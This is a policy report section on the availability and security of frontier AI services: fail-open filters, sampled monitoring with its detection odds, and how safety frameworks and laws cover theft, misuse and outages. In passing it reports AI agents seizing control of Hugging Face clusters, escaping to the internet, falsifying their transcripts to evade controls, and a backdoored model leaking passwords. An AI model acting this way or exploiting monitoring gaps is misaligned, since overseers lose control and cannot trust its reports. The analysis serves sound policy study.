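A control can also fail open without any overload, and this can go unnoticed for much longer than an outage. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic ran its models for outside contractors without the filters that block dangerous biology questions. About 50,000 people had roughly 133 million exchanges with the models. The setting that switched off the filters also switched off the record of what they would have caught, so the service appeared to be working normally. Anthropic later searched the conversations it had kept and found no evidence of worrying misuse.

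Most of Anthropic's monitoring of its own internal use happens afterwards and covers only a sample, so it cannot fail closed. For one type of internal traffic, the monitor reads 0.2% of requests. The chance that it reads at least one of a series of harmful requests is:

1 − 0.998ⁿ, where n is the number of harmful requests

The chance of sampling at least one request is about 2% for a campaign of ten requests and about 86% for one of 1,000, so this kind of monitoring can catch a long campaign but will usually miss a short one. Human review also limits detection, since researchers review only about 50 of the flagged cases a week. If traffic doubled and the monitoring budget stayed the same, the sampled share would fall by half with no visible failure.

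### Dependence on AI services

An outage matters more when people have no good substitute. In November 2023, a ChatGPT outage stopped some customer-support software, which was annoying but rarely dangerous. By 2026, security teams were using AI models to find software flaws and investigate break-ins.

Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to its Mythos model through a programme called Project Glasswing. According to R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026), Mozilla used it to fix 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs. Cloudflare also protects AI services against denial-of-service attacks. If Cloudflare came to rely on such a model for its own defence, a failure at Cloudflare or at the model's developer could weaken the other.

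How much an outage matters depends on the task. A team using a model to look for old bugs loses a day if the model is unavailable for a day, but the same delay during a break-in could decide the outcome. The agents at Hugging Face gained administrator-level control of several computing clusters in less than 13 hours, so a half-day outage could have covered most of that time.

Hugging Face ran an open-weight model on its own machines after commercial models refused to help. That model would also have worked during an outage at OpenAI or Anthropic. In July 2026, more than 70 companies, including Google and Microsoft, made the related argument that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*.

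Organisations that run their own model take on security work that a provider would otherwise do. Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises* (2026) describes a test in which researchers hid a backdoor in an open-weight Qwen model, which revealed a project's passwords when it encountered the trigger. Microsoft and Nvidia recommend checking a cryptographic signature to confirm that a downloaded model is the one its developer published, because testing cannot establish where a file came from. A security team that wants a backup model for emergencies should therefore download and check it well in advance.

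### What the companies have promised

The main safety policies of Anthropic and OpenAI deal with severe harm from their models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version effective 8 July, requires regular risk reports and provides for outside reviews. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bases safeguards and security controls on how dangerous a model's abilities are. Neither policy promises that customers will be able to use the service. Such promises belong in commercial contracts, where the usual remedy is a refund.

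*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examines one developer's framework that refers directly to RAND's security levels. The developer recommends a level equivalent to SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but adds that the whole industry would have to adopt it together. When Anthropic revised its policy in 2026, it similarly wrote that some protections against states would probably be difficult or impossible for one company to achieve alone. This reasoning is understandable, because strict security slows a company down while its rivals keep going, but it leaves companies' commitments weakest against the most capable attackers.

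Anthropic described its recent security work on 31 August 2026, after its models had broken into real organisations' systems during tests. Most of the work had started in April:

- It reduced the number of people and programs with permanent access to weights or customer data.
- It set its computing clusters to block outbound traffic by default and required internal services to verify one another's identity.
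- It moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and paused most new features.
- It asked outside testers to use sealed environments, check them before each test and monitor the models in real time.

The first two measures protect mainly against theft, and the last against harm by Anthropic's own models. Only the engineers' reliability work has much to do with availability.

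These changes followed a serious lapse in detection. The earliest incident, in April, went unnoticed for about three months, according to a letter to Anthropic from the Office of Rep. Casar, a US congressman. Anthropic began looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI announced its role in the Hugging Face attack. It has since promised to publish what it learns about its models' behaviour on a regular schedule with clear criteria.

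Babel (2025), a Ukrainian news site, relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had tightened its security by keeping much of its technology on isolated systems, using fingerprint checks in its offices and blocking unapproved internet connections. Yet in May 2026 OpenAI's agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a service that the company had deliberately connected. Blocking unapproved connections still leaves a system dependent on the security of the approved ones.

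After the July attack, OpenAI concentrated on containing its own agents. If California is right that a training run continued for two hours after OpenAI's systems detected an escape on 20 September, OpenAI had improved its detection more than its response.

### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to protect both the models and the physical infrastructure they run on. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, that explains how to comply. Signatories must decide which attackers they intend to stop, including insiders and non-state outsiders. They must also report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the theft of model weights, within five days of learning about it.

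The code deals with availability only indirectly. If a model's failure seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure, such as a power grid, the developer would have two days to report it. An ordinary ChatGPT outage would not come close to that threshold, however many people it affected.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they protect unreleased weights and to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if life is in imminent danger. But theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign intelligence service could copy a model and keep it for years without triggering the duty to report.

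The Hugging Face attack is also a poor fit for the act's list of incidents, because nobody was hurt and no weights were stolen. It might qualify under a clause about models that deceive their developers to evade controls, since some agents falsified their transcripts. California's suit against OpenAI relies on older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and shortens the reporting period to 72 hours. It is also aimed at severe harm and does not require a chatbot to stay online.

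| Commitment or law | Theft of weights | Misuse or loss of control | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's frameworks | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU code of practice | Yes | Yes | Only if a failure seriously disrupts critical infrastructure |
| California's act | Yes, but theft is reportable only after death or injury | Yes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| EU's NIS2 directive | As part of general security duties | No | Yes, for cloud providers, data centres and CDNs |

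The main exception is NIS2, the EU's general cybersecurity law, in the last row. It treats a serious loss of availability as a reportable incident, with a first warning due within 24 hours. It lists cloud providers, data centres and CDNs but not AI developers. A denial-of-service attack could therefore trigger a report if it brought down a developer's cloud provider, but might not if it brought down only the chatbot.

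### Should AI services count as critical infrastructure?

Governments use the label "critical infrastructure" for services, such as electricity and water, whose failure would endanger the public. The label can bring security requirements, inspections and help from intelligence agencies.

Supporters of stricter rules worry mostly about theft and sabotage. In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Arnold (2025) argues that the United States should treat leading AI companies as strategic national assets. He points out that secure data centres take years to build, while models improve within months. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, told the Financial Times that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that developers report their protections to the government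 and, at the highest security levels, seek help from intelligence agencies. RAND also expects that SL5 will require government help.

The argument from availability is newer and depends on how people use the models. If hospitals or security teams can't work safely without a particular AI service, its outages become a public problem. The company would bear only part of the harm, so market pressure alone would produce too little protection.

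Opponents of heavy regulation reply that the companies already have strong reasons to protect their products and that strict rules would slow them down in competition with China. The first argument is more convincing for outages, which customers notice immediately, than for stolen weights, which a company may not discover or announce. Most customers can also switch to another chatbot or wait an hour during an outage, which they cannot do when a water supply fails.

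The critical infrastructure label would not guarantee security either. RAND notes that foreign states can already penetrate many kinds of American critical infrastructure, so the existing requirements have not been enough to keep them out.

A duty to keep AI services running could make them less safe. OpenAI had to stop its agents to end the Hugging Face attack, and Anthropic paused tests and some training while it repaired its controls. A company that faced penalties for downtime might hesitate to switch off a model that was behaving dangerously, or might set its filters to let requests through when the filters fail.

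It would make more sense to treat the security of model weights and the availability of services as separate problems. The case for binding rules on the security of weights is strong, because theft is hard to detect, impossible to reverse and harmful to people who never chose to rely on the company. For availability, it would be enough to regulate the uses on which lives depend. Regulators could require a hospital that relies on an AI model to have a tested backup, for example, just as it keeps a generator for power cuts.
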